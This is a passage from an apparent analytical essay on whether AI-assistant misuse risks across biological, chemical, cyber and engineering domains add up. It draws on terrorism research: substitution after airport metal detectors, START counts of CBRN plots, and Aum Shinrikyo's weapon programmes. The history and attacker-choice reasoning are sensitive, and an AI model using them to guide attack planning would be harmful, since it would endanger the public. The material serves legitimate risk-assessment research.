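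For most of these events, the draft counts only successful attacks, such as the release of an agent, and leaves out plots that the authorities stopped or devices that failed. This is one of the public assumptions, and it would make overlap hard to measure even for someone with access to the secret figures. Ten attackers who succeed half the time and 500 who succeed one time in 100 both produce an average of five successes. But competition for attackers depends on the number of attempts, because failed attempts also use up people's time and money.

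GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) reported that more than 20 such assessments since 2004 had cost at least $70 million. It found that DHS had used them to directly inform only 2 of the 12 response plans GAO examined.

### When a weaker option lowers the total

Assuming fixed selection shares can make help with one more kind of attack appear to make the world safer. Suppose, in an invented example, that attackers choose equally between two methods, one with an expected harm of 100 per attempt and the other with 20. The average is 60. Adding a third method with an expected harm of 5, again with equal shares, lowers the average to about 42.

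In the model where everyone chooses the most harmful method, the harm per attempt stays at 100 when the third method arrives. To tell whether the fall to 42 is real, an analyst has to know where the third method's users came from.

Equal shares provide no such reason. They can also make the answer depend on how the analyst lists the methods. If the analyst lists two versions of the first method separately, the harms become 100, 100 and 20, and equal shares give an average of 73 instead of 60. Transport economists know a similar problem. If half of commuters drive and half take a blue bus, adding an identical red bus should only split the bus passengers. A rule that takes an equal proportion from each existing choice would wrongly predict that many drivers switch to the bus.

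If the new method attracts nobody, the average harm stays at 60. If a quarter of attackers choose it and its harm is 5, the average depends on which methods they would otherwise have used. It falls to about 56 if they all come from the method with a harm of 20, about 46 if they come equally from both existing methods, and about 36 if they all come from the worst method.

DHS's shares were not equal, but the problem could still arise. DHS planned to include more agents in its 2008 update. Since the shares have to add up to 1, any share given to a new agent has to come from the others, so adding a weak agent could lower the calculated risk. Readers of the 2006 assessment would not have noticed, because DHS had scaled the results to add up to 1.

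A weaker option would reduce harm in some circumstances. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, models an attacker who can strike only one target, perhaps because an attack would use up the attacker's resources or lead to capture. The targets can also stand for different kinds of attack on one city, such as nuclear and biological. The attacker multiplies each option's value to the attacker by its chance of success, and chooses the option with the highest result. That value may differ from the harm to the defender, because the attacker may also care about publicity or how difficult and costly the attack would be.

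In such a model, a defender can make the less valuable target so hard to attack that attackers move to the more valuable one. Bier shows that the defender may then do better by making the less valuable target somewhat easier to attack, even if this saves no money. Bier adds that occasional small or moderate attacks could be a sign that a defensive strategy is working.

The same effect could follow if an assistant made a less harmful attack easier. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten attackers choose between two methods. A successful attack does 20 units of harm with the less harmful method and 100 with the more harmful one. The less harmful method succeeds one time in ten, for an average of 2 units per attempt, and the more harmful one succeeds half the time, for an average of 50. If two attackers choose the less harmful method and eight choose the other, the expected harm is 2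 × 2 + 8 × 50 = 404 units.

An assistant then raises the lesser method's chance of success to 40 per cent, and three people switch to it. Expected harm across both methods becomes 5 × 8 + 5 × 50 = 290 units, which is 114 fewer than before. An analyst who looked only at the lesser method would see harm rise from 4 units to 40 and report an uplift of 36.

This result holds only if some people who would have used the worse method settle for a less harmful one, and if the easier method doesn't attract too many people who would otherwise have done nothing. In the example, each newcomer adds 8 units of harm, so fifteen of them would more than cancel the benefit. Bier accounts for this second effect by giving the attacker an opportunity cost, so an attack must be worth more to the attacker than not attacking. Making one method easier or harder can then change the number of attacks as well as their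 type.

The first condition is unlikely to hold for anyone who wants to kill as many people as possible. People in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" would have little interest in a less destructive method unless the worse one was out of reach. The condition is more plausible for people who want publicity or revenge, or who want to finish a plot before the police find them. A pool may contain both kinds of attacker. An analyst who credits an assistant with drawing people away from a worse method should therefore have evidence, beyond a weighted average, that those people would otherwise have pursued it and would settle for less.

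### The dispute over attackers' choices

The National Research Council objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events with fixed probabilities. Because terrorists can react to defences, it concluded that the probability of each choice should be an output of the analysis rather than an input supplied by experts.

In the clearest example, scientists discover that an agent is far more or less harmful than they had thought. DHS could change its estimate of the consequences, but the National Research Council found that the selection probabilities would not change. In principle, the experts could build attackers' reactions to such discoveries into their answers, but they would have to work through the attacker's whole decision, with all its alternatives and outcomes. The committee saw no evidence that they had done this.

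The committee recommended models in which terrorists observe American defences and try to achieve their own objectives as fully as possible. In one proposal, the defender makes visible investments, the attacker responds to them, and the defender then uses what those investments provided to limit the damage. The committee accepted that nobody can predict exactly what terrorists will do. It wanted to know how bad the risk would be if they chose well, and called the result a conservative estimate.

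If attackers aim to do the most harm, this approach replaces the weighted average with the maximum. In the example with harms of 100, 20 and 5, the result is 100 instead of 42, and the third method no longer lowers the risk. The maximum may be too high for real attackers, who make mistakes and have other aims, but it is an upper limit for a pool in which each person makes one attempt.

In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues, including Bennett of DHS, defended the use of probabilities in estimating terrorism risk. According to Brown and Cox, Ezell's group held that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that estimates about terrorists are not fundamentally different in this respect from estimates about natural hazards or engineered systems. The group considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. On this view, a selection share summarizes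 what the experts know, which can include how terrorists think.

Brown and Cox answered with examples in which the estimate affects the attacker's choice. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they seem unlikely to succeed, and chooses the middle one. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. Another attacker, who has no idea which attack would work, might copy the experts' first choice. The experts' top prediction would then come true even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

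Their other objection applies even if the defender keeps the estimates secret. In the earlier example, the attacker can afford either plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance, but not both. Suppose a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can concentrate on one plan and cut its deaths to 100,000, or spread the money and cut the deaths from either plan to 200,000. Given the initial probabilities, the attacker should choose B, so the defender would concentrate on B.

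But if the attacker can check beforehand whether B would work and switch to A if it wouldn't, concentrating the money on B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while spreading it saves 576,000. If the attacker's research could change the chances only slightly, B would still be the attacker's obvious choice, and the defender would be right to concentrate on it. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much attackers can learn that analysts don't know.

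Ezell replied that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that small invented examples don't prove that other methods would work for a full assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, responded that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The second argument is logically correct, but it doesn't answer Ezell's practical point, because a model can be right about how attackers reason and still need information that nobody has.

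The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict human conflict. Ezell cited a military forecasting project with a standard of 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the project which found that a very simple model could come close to that standard, largely by assuming that what happened last time would happen again. A model that relied only on past values would miss the start and end of every conflict. Selection shares based on past attacks would have the same weakness. They might describe terrorists' habits fairly well until something changed their options, as a general assistant would.

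Ezell and colleagues have a reasonable case when the goal is to estimate present risk, because shares from well-informed experts may be closer to the truth than an assumption that every attacker finds the most harmful plan. The NRC's criticism is stronger when the question is how risks add up. An analyst then has to compare attackers' choices without the assistant, when it helps in one domain, and when it helps in all of them. One fixed set of shares can't describe all those situations. Experts could estimate a new set for each, but they would have to explain why people move from one method to another, which is the analysis that the NRC asked for.

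### Where to put safeguards

The best way to reduce a risk also depends on whether it comes from chance or from someone's choice. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, studied how to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. In their model, the best policy against a chance danger such as an earthquake is to concentrate the money on the sites where it reduces expected harm the most. Against an adversary, the best policy is to spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site or sites. Both policies differ from the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

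The first example in this section shows the difference. Each of the 100 attackers could do 3 units of harm in the first domain, 2 in the second, or 1 through their outside option. Suppose a developer has the resources to cut the harm per attempt by a total of 2 units, split between the domains in any way.

| How the developer divides the 2 units (invented figures) | Harm per attempt, first domain | Harm per attempt, second domain | Sum | Total |
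|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 3 | 2 | 300 | 200 |
| All on the first domain | 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to the one-at-a-time estimates | 1.67 | 1.33 | 100 | 67 |
| So that both domains are equally harmful | 1.5 | 1.5 | 100 | 50 |

The three plans reduce the sum equally. If safeguards worked slightly better in the first domain, putting all the resources there would reduce the sum the most. But that plan would reduce the total the least, because all the attackers would move to the second domain. Half the resources would bring the first domain down to 2 units, and the other half would achieve nothing.

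The advantage of spreading safeguards depends on how many attackers could use either method. If half could use only the first method and half only the second, nobody could switch, and all three plans would leave a total of 50. A developer who doesn't know how many attackers could switch has a reason to prefer the last plan, which is the best of the three if all of them could and no worse than the others if none could.

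Separate teams may find it hard to reach that plan. Bier compares one defender responsible for every target with several who each protect their own. When one of the separate defenders improves security, some attackers move to other targets, and the defender counts this as a success. The others respond by improving their own security. Together they spend more than a single defender would, and part of the spending only moves attacks from one target to another. Bier suggests that the US Postal Service may have shifted some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express when it made the mail more secure.

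Bier's argument is about government agencies that consider only the costs and benefits in their own field, but it would apply equally to four teams that each manage one domain of misuse. A biology team could correctly report that its safeguards had halved the number of biological attempts. If some of those attackers had turned to chemistry, the total number of attempts would have fallen by less, and the biology team's figures would not show the shift.

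## Whether attackers switch methods when one becomes harder or easier

A shared pool of attackers makes the total risk smaller than the sum of the risks in each domain only if those attackers switch methods when one becomes harder or easier. Economists and criminologists have long disagreed about how readily terrorists do this. Much of the disagreement concerns the screening of passengers with metal detectors, which began at US airports on 5 January 1973 and spread to airports elsewhere. Screening made it much harder to hijack an aircraft but no harder to kidnap a diplomat.

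### What happened after 1973

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks, those involving more than one country, from 1968 to 1988. They combined two techniques. Vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type. Intervention analysis adds a variable that changes from 0 to 1 when a policy takes effect. For hijackings, the model looks roughly like this:

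hijackings this quarter = baseline + effects of recent attacks of all types + c × D + random variation

D is 0 before the detectors and 1 afterwards, so c is the change in hijackings that the recent history of attacks doesn't explain. Every other type of attack has its own equation and value of c. If hijackers had turned to kidnapping, c would be negative for hijackings and positive for kidnappings.

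Enders and Sandler found that hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, while kidnappings, sieges with hostages and assassinations rose. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that hijackings fell by 14 per quarter, from just over 16 before 1973, while other hostage incidents rose by almost 12 and assassinations by 7.

After the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the compounds increased. By contrast, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) found that international agreements had no discernible effect. That fits the economic theory, because an unenforced agreement doesn't make any method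 harder to use.

*Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Bocchino's article from the University of Alabama, where Enders worked, describes the result as a one-for-one switch into other logistically complex attacks. On this account, the detectors reduced hijackings without changing the total number of terrorist incidents. The estimates match this only loosely, since the increase in hostage incidents offset about six-sevenths of the decrease in hijackings. With assassinations included, the increases exceeded the decrease by about five attacks per quarter.

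In 2006, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research on crime, they found about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, with no statistically significant change in the combined total. This is weaker support than five studies might suggest, because all of them evaluated the security measures of the early 1970s and four used data from 1968 to 1988. They are more like repeated analyses of one event than separate tests. The change in the combined total could also be large even though it was not statistically significant.

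Even if terrorists had replaced each prevented hijacking with exactly one other attack, the total harm could have changed. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, note that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. Judging metal detectors by hijackings alone would have missed the harm from these kidnappings.

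### Who stopped hijacking

The fall in hijackings and the rise in other attacks may not have involved the same people. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) studied 826 hijacking attempts around the world up to 1985. It used survival analysis to estimate how policies and other conditions affected the time until the next attempt. It classified only 123 of the attempts as terrorist, meaning that the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands. Many of the other hijackers wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba.

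Within about a month of introducing metal detectors in early 1973, the United States also signed an agreement with Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers and began to require police at passenger checkpoints. Dugan and colleagues estimated that these measures together cut the rate of non-terrorist hijacking attempts by about 63 per cent. They estimated a fall of about 47 per cent in terrorist attempts, but it was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the policies had no impact on terrorists.

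Their figures are too uncertain to support so firm a conclusion. There were so few terrorist cases that the 95 per cent range for the effect runs from a fall of about 76 per cent to a rise of about 17 per cent. Dugan and colleagues call the difference between the two groups only weak support for the idea that terrorists responded less.

Dugan and colleagues' count of terrorist hijackings is a bigger problem for the one-for-one claim. They count only 123 in the whole period up to 1985, but Sandler's average of 16 hijackings per quarter implies about 320 from 1968 to 1972 alone. Most of those 320 were therefore not terrorism by Dugan and colleagues' definition. Enders and Sandler's data could still include many of them, because the database they used counts flights that hijackers forced to Cuba for political purposes, including asylum. Someone who wanted to reach Cuba had no obvious reason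 to take up kidnapping or assassination instead, so much of the fall in hijackings probably came from people who did not switch to another method.

If so, some of the new kidnappers must have come from elsewhere. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler mention one possible source: Palestinians who joined terrorist groups in anger at how German police handled the hostage-takers at the 1972 Munich Olympics. New recruits would increase hostage-taking without anyone changing methods. In a model with a single policy date, c includes the effect of any lasting change that began around then, whatever caused it.

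There is still good reason to think some groups switched. Hijackings and other hostage-takings often moved in opposite directions between 1968 and 1990, not only in 1973. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler explain that both offered ransom, the release of prisoners and wide publicity. A group that could no longer hijack aircraft could pursue the same aims by kidnapping, with much the same people and weapons.

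### Displacement and the spread of benefits

Criminologists call a shift of crime to another place, target or method *displacement*. The opposite effect is *diffusion of benefits*, in which a preventive measure also reduces crimes that it does not directly address, perhaps because offenders overestimate how far it reaches. If a general assistant's safeguards on biology improved, displacement would lead some attackers to turn to chemistry, while diffusion of benefits would reduce chemical attempts too.

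Ordinary crime is often displaced less than one might expect. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, a review of policing focused on small high-crime areas, includes an experiment in Jersey City. Prostitution fell by 45 per cent at one targeted location and drug crime by 58 per cent at another. Interviews with arrested people confirmed that offenders had not moved to the surrounding streets, where crime also fell. But drug dealers depend on customers who know where to find them, so they may be less willing to change places than terrorists are to change targets.

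Some research on terrorism supports this. Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, tested whether three security measures had led terrorists to change their weapons, targets or types of attack, and found no displacement in most cases. *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits into Evaluations of Counterterrorism*, a University of Maryland thesis on animal-rights and environmental extremists, found no evidence that government action had displaced their activity.

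The effect of metal detectors is less clear when the analysis covers only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before 1973, which excludes the lone hijackers who wanted a flight to Cuba. Time-series models for these groups suggest a mixture of displacement and diffusion that varied with the type of attack, the target and the weapon, rather than one-for-one substitution.

Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, used data from 1994 to 2013 and found that attacks on American targets fell both at home and abroad after security was tightened following the attacks of 11 September 2001. If terrorists had simply looked for easier American targets, attacks abroad should have increased as security at home improved. The researchers attribute the result to most foreign groups hostile to the United States fighting local conflicts, and to few having the means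 to attack in distant countries.

That finding is less decisive than it looks, because the United States was also attacking al-Qaida's camps, leaders and finances. Sandler argues that policies which reduce terrorists' resources should reduce attacks of every kind. A general fall in attacks could therefore reflect weaker groups rather than benefits spreading from better-protected targets to others. The remaining attacks were also more often deadly. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020), in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, found that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23 per cent to about 64 per cent. The rise was 18 percentage points when Iraq and Afghanistan were excluded. Counting attacks alone would miss this change, as it would have missed the casualties from kidnapping in the 1970s.

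Overall, the evidence suggests that attackers sometimes switch methods when one becomes harder or easier, mainly between methods that serve the same purpose and need similar skills. It doesn't support assuming that every prevented attack leads to another attack elsewhere.

### Why attackers keep to familiar weapons

Bombings account for over half of all transnational terrorist attacks since 1968, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler. Specialists often explain such figures by saying that terrorists prefer weapons they know and want their operations to succeed. If that is right, attackers will be slow to switch from a familiar method, even when another becomes easier.

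Attackers keep to familiar methods partly because new ones take more effort. *Adversary Group Decision-Making Regarding Choice of Attack Methods* (Burns, 2017) presents a literature review by Knight, Keane and Murphy, who observe that conventional attacks are easier to plan and prepare. They divide the decision into three stages (setting a strategic direction, incubation, and planning and preparation) and argue that influences at each stage can lead a group towards convention or innovation. An assistant that made unfamiliar methods easier to plan would remove one reason for keeping to the old ones.

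Attackers also choose methods for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. The Accelerationism Research Consortium's *The Significance of Firearms in Militant Accelerationist Attacks* describes extremists who value guns partly as symbols and partly because a shooting may provoke gun-control laws that further divide Americans. A chemical weapon would not provoke such laws, however easy it became to make. Mihell Hale argues in a University of Nottingham thesis that a group's strategy, such as provoking a government or outbidding rival groups, helps determine its targets and weapons. Attackers may therefore not see two methods as interchangeable, even if both would kill a similar number of people.

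Jackson and Frelinger (2007), in *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, examined a random sample of terrorist incidents and found that groups differ significantly in how they approach technology and in how versatile their weapons are. A single switching rate for all attackers would hide these differences.

*Predicting Novel Terrorism* (Lampe, Herschinger and colleagues, 2024) disputes the view that terrorists avoid novelty. It defines a novel attack as the first use in a country of a particular combination of weapon, type of attack and target. By that definition, the attacks of 11 September were novel even though hijacking and attacks on businesses were familiar. A group can innovate in this way with weapons it already understands, so such innovation is weaker evidence that groups will take up a field in which they have no experience, such as microbiology.

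Their data also show why switching is hard to observe. Of the 1,121 organisations they could link to attacks between 2005 and 2016, 464 attacked only once, so those groups' records can't show whether they would have changed methods. A list of attacks also leaves out the methods that people considered and abandoned. *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (Jensen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap. It covers 1,306 recent crimes, including foiled and failed plots, and includes the weapons that people intended to use. But a plot that police discover early may reveal only the plotter's latest choice.

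### When a method becomes easier

Metal detectors made one method harder, whereas a general assistant would make several easier, so the response to the detectors might overstate how many attackers would switch because of an assistant. A group that can no longer hijack aircraft has to find another method or stop, but a group whose bombs still work can ignore a new option. The simple model of a shared pool doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that attackers respond only to how the methods compare.

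Drones are a recent example of a method that has become easier. HSToday's *Strategic Lethality Trends in the Use of Explosives by Terrorist Organizations* reports that terrorist attacks with drones rose from 209 in 2023 to 503 in 2024, while firearms remained a primary weapon. Groups can therefore adopt a new technology quickly, but the increase doesn't show how many drone attacks replaced attacks by other methods. An organisation with many members can add drones without giving up guns, unlike an attacker who has only one attempt.

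Making one part of an attack easier may attract few people if another part remains hard. ICSR's *Violent Extremist Innovation* (2021) found that racially and ethnically motivated extremists had used drones to scout targets, but not yet to deliver weapons. It suggests that a suitable payload may have been too difficult to obtain in Western countries.

A run of successes can make a method look easier. Dugan and colleagues found that new hijacking attempts came sooner after several successes close together. They also describe a 1986 study by Holden, which found that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States between 1968 and 1972 led to an average of two more ransom attempts, but not to more hijackings for transport. A widely reported attack that succeeded with an assistant's help might likewise produce imitators in one domain without drawing people from the others. If those imitators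 would otherwise have done nothing, the total number of attackers would grow.

The main limit of the comparison with hijacking is that other methods of attack can differ much more from each other. A hijacker who turned to kidnapping could keep the same weapons, accomplices and demands. Someone moving from guns to a biological weapon would need different materials and skills, and probably much more time. An assistant could supply some of the knowledge, but the hijacking studies can't show how many people would then switch. Cyber attacks also differ in their effects, since they may disrupt a service without killing anyone. One could replace a bombing for someone who wants disruption, but not for someone who mainly wants to kill. Biological and chemical weapons are closer to each other in purpose, so switching between those two is more plausible than switching between either and cyber attacks.

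Attackers' reluctance to change methods would lower the risk, but it would not necessarily bring the total closer to the sum of the one-at-a-time estimates. In the earlier invented example, 100 attackers could all use either of two methods. The estimates were 200 and 100, and the total was 200, or two-thirds of their sum. If 90 of those attackers refused to give up their usual gun or vehicle, the estimates would fall to 20 and 10 and the total to 20, which is still two-thirds of the sum.

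That attackers generally stick to guns and bombs is therefore weak evidence of whether the risks add up. Adding the risks from each domain would give the exact total only if each of the few people willing to abandon those weapons would consider just one alternative.

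## Whether the same people would attempt biological, chemical, cyber and engineering attacks

The more attackers the domains have in common, the further the total risk can fall below the sum of the risks in each domain. The best public counts come from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, which keeps databases of attempts by individuals and non-state groups to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These databases don't cover computer intrusion, so the evidence on cyber attackers has to come mainly from their motives.

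### Plots that involved more than one weapon

Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, summarises 593 events from 1990 to 2024, nearly all with an ideological motive. They include attacks, failed attempts, and plots that the perpetrators abandoned or the authorities stopped. About 456 events (76.9 per cent) involved a chemical agent and about 132 (22.3 per cent) a biological one. In 51 events the perpetrators explored both. So about 39 per cent of the biological events also involved a chemical agent, but only about 11 per cent of the chemical events also involved a biological agent.

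Radiological material appeared in 9.6 per cent of events, and attempts to get nuclear material in 3 per cent. The four percentages add up to 111.8 because some events involved more than one weapon type and were counted more than once. These extra counts total about 70, and the 51 plots with both chemical and biological agents account for most of them. At most about 20 events can therefore have combined radiological or nuclear material with another weapon type.

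An earlier version of the database, which ran to 2020, had 565 events, 60 of them (10.6 per cent) with more than one type of agent. That share is consistent with the newer figures but hardly independent of them, since most of the events are the same.

Counting events probably understates the overlap, because a group that plots a chemical attack one year and a biological attack the next appears as two events with one agent each. START also has a database of 541 identified individuals, going back to 1932, which includes criminals with no ideological motive. It links 416 of them to chemical agents and 245 to biological ones. Those figures add up to 120 more than the number of people, so at least 120 people are in both categories. Only 19 are linked to radiological agents, so if everyone belongs to at least one of the three categories, the overlap is at most 139. By this count, 49 to 57 per cent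 of the biological actors were also chemical actors, and 29 to 33 per cent of the chemical actors were also biological ones.

These figures probably err in the other direction, overstating the overlap. Binder explains that many people are listed under several agents because they belonged to groups that used several, so a chemist who did no biological work could count as a biological actor. Reasonable rough limits for the share of biological attackers who would personally consider chemicals are 39 and 57 per cent.

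Lone attackers seem less versatile than groups. A smaller START database covers 71 purely criminal events, such as poisonings, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Individuals carried out 87 per cent of them, and the perpetrators explored more than one type of agent in only three, or about 4 per cent. Formal groups were responsible for almost two-thirds of the ideological events. Perpetrators explored both chemical and biological agents in about 9 per cent of all the ideological events, without counting other combinations. Three criminal cases are too few to settle the matter, but a group has the advantage of being able to give each weapon to a different specialist.

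### What the counts leave uncertain

Toxins, which are poisons made by living things, blur the line between chemical and biological weapons. They made up 51 per cent of the biological events, and every biological attack or attempted attack since 2011 has used one. A toxin doesn't spread from person to person, so someone who plans to use one has more in common with a poisoner than with the attackers in Righetti's model, who release an engineered virus. Some of the overlap between chemical and biological attackers may therefore be people who considered more than one poison. The published totals don't show how many people who wanted to start an epidemic also considered chemicals.

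A few organisations also account for much of the record. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), which uses an earlier version of the START data, counts about 400 chemical incidents from 1990 to 2020. The twelve most active organisations were responsible for 212 of these, more than half, including 43 by ISIS and 28 each by Aum Shinrikyo and Chechen rebels. The percentages could therefore shift considerably if two or three groups changed their habits.

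Many of the chemical attackers were insurgents. At least 43 per cent of the attacks in START's main database took place during an active insurgency, and Binder finds very little sign that insurgent groups made a serious effort with biological or radiological weapons. This helps to explain why so few chemical events also involved biological agents. An armed group trying to drive soldiers out of a position can use poisonous gas, but a disease that takes days to cause symptoms and may infect its own fighters would be much less useful.

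Past choices also reflect how hard each weapon was to make. According to the National Academies, an attacker first chooses between familiar weapons and something new, and only the few who want an unconventional weapon then choose between chemical, biological and other kinds. Those who choose chemicals do so mainly because they believe chemicals are easier to get and use. They might consider biology if an assistant made it easier, so the 11 per cent could rise.

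Other attackers would be unlikely to switch to another kind of weapon. The National Academies list three strong reasons, unrelated to ease, for preferring chemicals: a leader's personal fascination with them, an ideology that specifically involves them, and a wish to avenge an earlier chemical attack. Help with biological weapons would not satisfy someone who wanted that kind of revenge.

### Aum Shinrikyo's weapon programmes

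Interviews with former leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, conducted by Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) for *Aum Shinrikyo*, explain at least in part why the cult changed weapons, which counts of events don't. One case can't show what is typical, and Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, complain that most research on these weapons relies on theory or a handful of prominent cases. But Aum attempted more kinds of weapon than almost any other group, so it is a useful test of whether one weapons programme takes resources from another.

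Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the cult's turn to mass violence to Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, in which it spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, then ordered members to obtain botulinum toxin. They sprayed what they had made near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, and nobody seems to have fallen ill. That autumn, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, so arrests unrelated to weapons stopped both programmes.

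In 1992 the cult resumed its biological work, this time with anthrax, and sent a delegation to Moscow. According to RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), the cult's main aim in Russia was to buy a nuclear weapon. Russian officials would not supply one. In 1993 the cult bought a sheep farm in Australia, where it planned to mine uranium and test chemical weapons, but it found little uranium. Its anthrax attacks that year failed, and so did a second attempt with botulinum toxin.

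The chemical programme had run alongside the others and eventually replaced them. Cult members used the nerve agent sarin to kill seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least twelve on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The cult had not entirely given up on biology. Shortly before the subway attack, it planned to release botulinum toxin at a station, but a member chose not to load the sprayers.

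The cult turned towards chemicals for several reasons. Its biological attacks had failed repeatedly, and Bleek reports that Asahara came to see American warnings about bioterrorism as a trick to lure groups like Aum away from more effective weapons. Richard Danzig, who led the interview study, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria requires hands-on experience, while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult also had a deadline, because Asahara had prophesied that Armageddon would begin in 1995, and RAND notes that the chemical programme was much further along than the nuclear one.

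There is no public breakdown of what each programme cost, but the cult does not seem to have had to choose between them for lack of money. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) cites Japanese government estimates that put the cult's assets at about $1 billion. One leader's notebook listed a price of $15 million for a nuclear weapon, about 1.5 per cent of that. The cult also had plenty of ordinary labour. Its science ministry had over 300 members, and police said that more than 100 people worked on a separate project to manufacture rifles. Asahara took 25 people to the Australian farm.

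Trusted people were much scarcer. Only about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, whichever weapon they used. Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology, ran the ministry responsible for both chemical and biological research and worked closely with the head of the chemical team. The leader's attention was another limit. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership for holding back the cult's chemical and nuclear work despite its wealth.

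In 1993, separate teams assessing biological, chemical and nuclear terrorism could each have correctly counted Aum as a threat. Adding their estimates would have overstated the danger if each team had assumed that the cult's inner circle would work only on that team's weapon. But Aum ran several programmes at once and kept trying after failures, so it doesn't fit the model in which each attacker gets one attempt. Its programmes competed for a small number of capable people, and an assistant that could stand in for a missing microbiologist would ease that shortage.

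Al-Qaida pursued a similar range of weapons. RAND judges that it and Aum showed more commitment to nuclear weapons than any other terrorist group. Al-Qaida first fell for swindlers selling fake or useless nuclear material, then consulted Pakistani nuclear scientists, and made little progress. The National Academies also link it to 16 chemical incidents. Few plots combined nuclear and chemical weapons, but the two groups that tried hardest to get nuclear weapons also pursued chemical ones.

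### Moving to bombs

Some people who give up on an unconventional weapon turn to a conventional one. START's main database has 32 plots that the plotters abandoned, and Binder found that at least 12 of them led to a conventional plot. In Britain in 2016, a couple planned an attack with the toxin ricin and then switched to a bomb. In Sydney in 2017, an Islamic State cell dropped a chemical plot, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, failed, and went back to chemicals before the police intervened.

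For these people, chemical weapons and explosives were alternatives, and an assistant could have helped with both. The true share may be higher than 37.5 per cent, because investigators may not have discovered every later plot. But the figure comes from a small group that had already lost faith in its first choice, so it is weak evidence about plotters whose chemical work was going well.

The overlap in the other direction must be much smaller. Most terrorists use guns and bombs and never choose between unconventional weapons. Binder suspects that a significant number of successful bombers may have considered chemical or biological weapons first, but nobody has shown this. If it is true, the pools overlap more than appears from the record of attacks.

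Binder also raises the possibility that, if an unconventional plot is likely to fail, a government might choose not to disrupt it in a way that sends the plotters back to bombs. The reasoning is the same as in Bier's model, where a defender can gain by leaving a less harmful option open. This reasoning depends on attackers being willing to switch, and the 12 cases are direct evidence that some are.

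### What cyber attackers want

Cyber attackers have a wider range of motives than people who seek chemical or biological weapons, and most of those motives give them little reason to attempt mass killing. Ransomware criminals, for example, lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment, so they need victims who can pay and the freedom to attack again. A chemical attack would bring in no ransom and would set off a far larger manhunt.

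State hackers spy, steal or sabotage for a government. Some may be prepared to cause great harm under orders, but a government that wanted a biological weapon would presumably give the job to a laboratory rather than to its hackers. Help from a public assistant would be unlikely to lead those hackers to attempt biological attacks on their own, so they should be counted separately from the people who might.

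Terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible may be willing to use any method, but a cyber attack would attract them mainly if it could disable something that keeps people alive or help with another weapon. Aum is a rare example of a terrorist group interested in hacking. According to RAND, Japanese police found in 2000 that members had broken into classified networks and taken information about nuclear facilities in several countries. The cult said it wanted to know how to respond to accidents. Whatever its purpose, Aum was looking for information and was already interested in nuclear weapons, so the case doesn't show that hackers in general are drawn to such weapons.

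Criminals who want money can still cause mass casualties. The 71 criminal events in START's smaller database killed at least 64 people and injured at least 3,180, and Binder notes that some of the largest casualty counts came from ignorance or indifference. Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal group released a toxic chemical in Hawaiian nightclubs five times, and it had access to a considerably more dangerous one through a fumigation company it controlled. The group came to chemical weapons through a business that already handled chemicals, and a ransomware gang has no comparable route.

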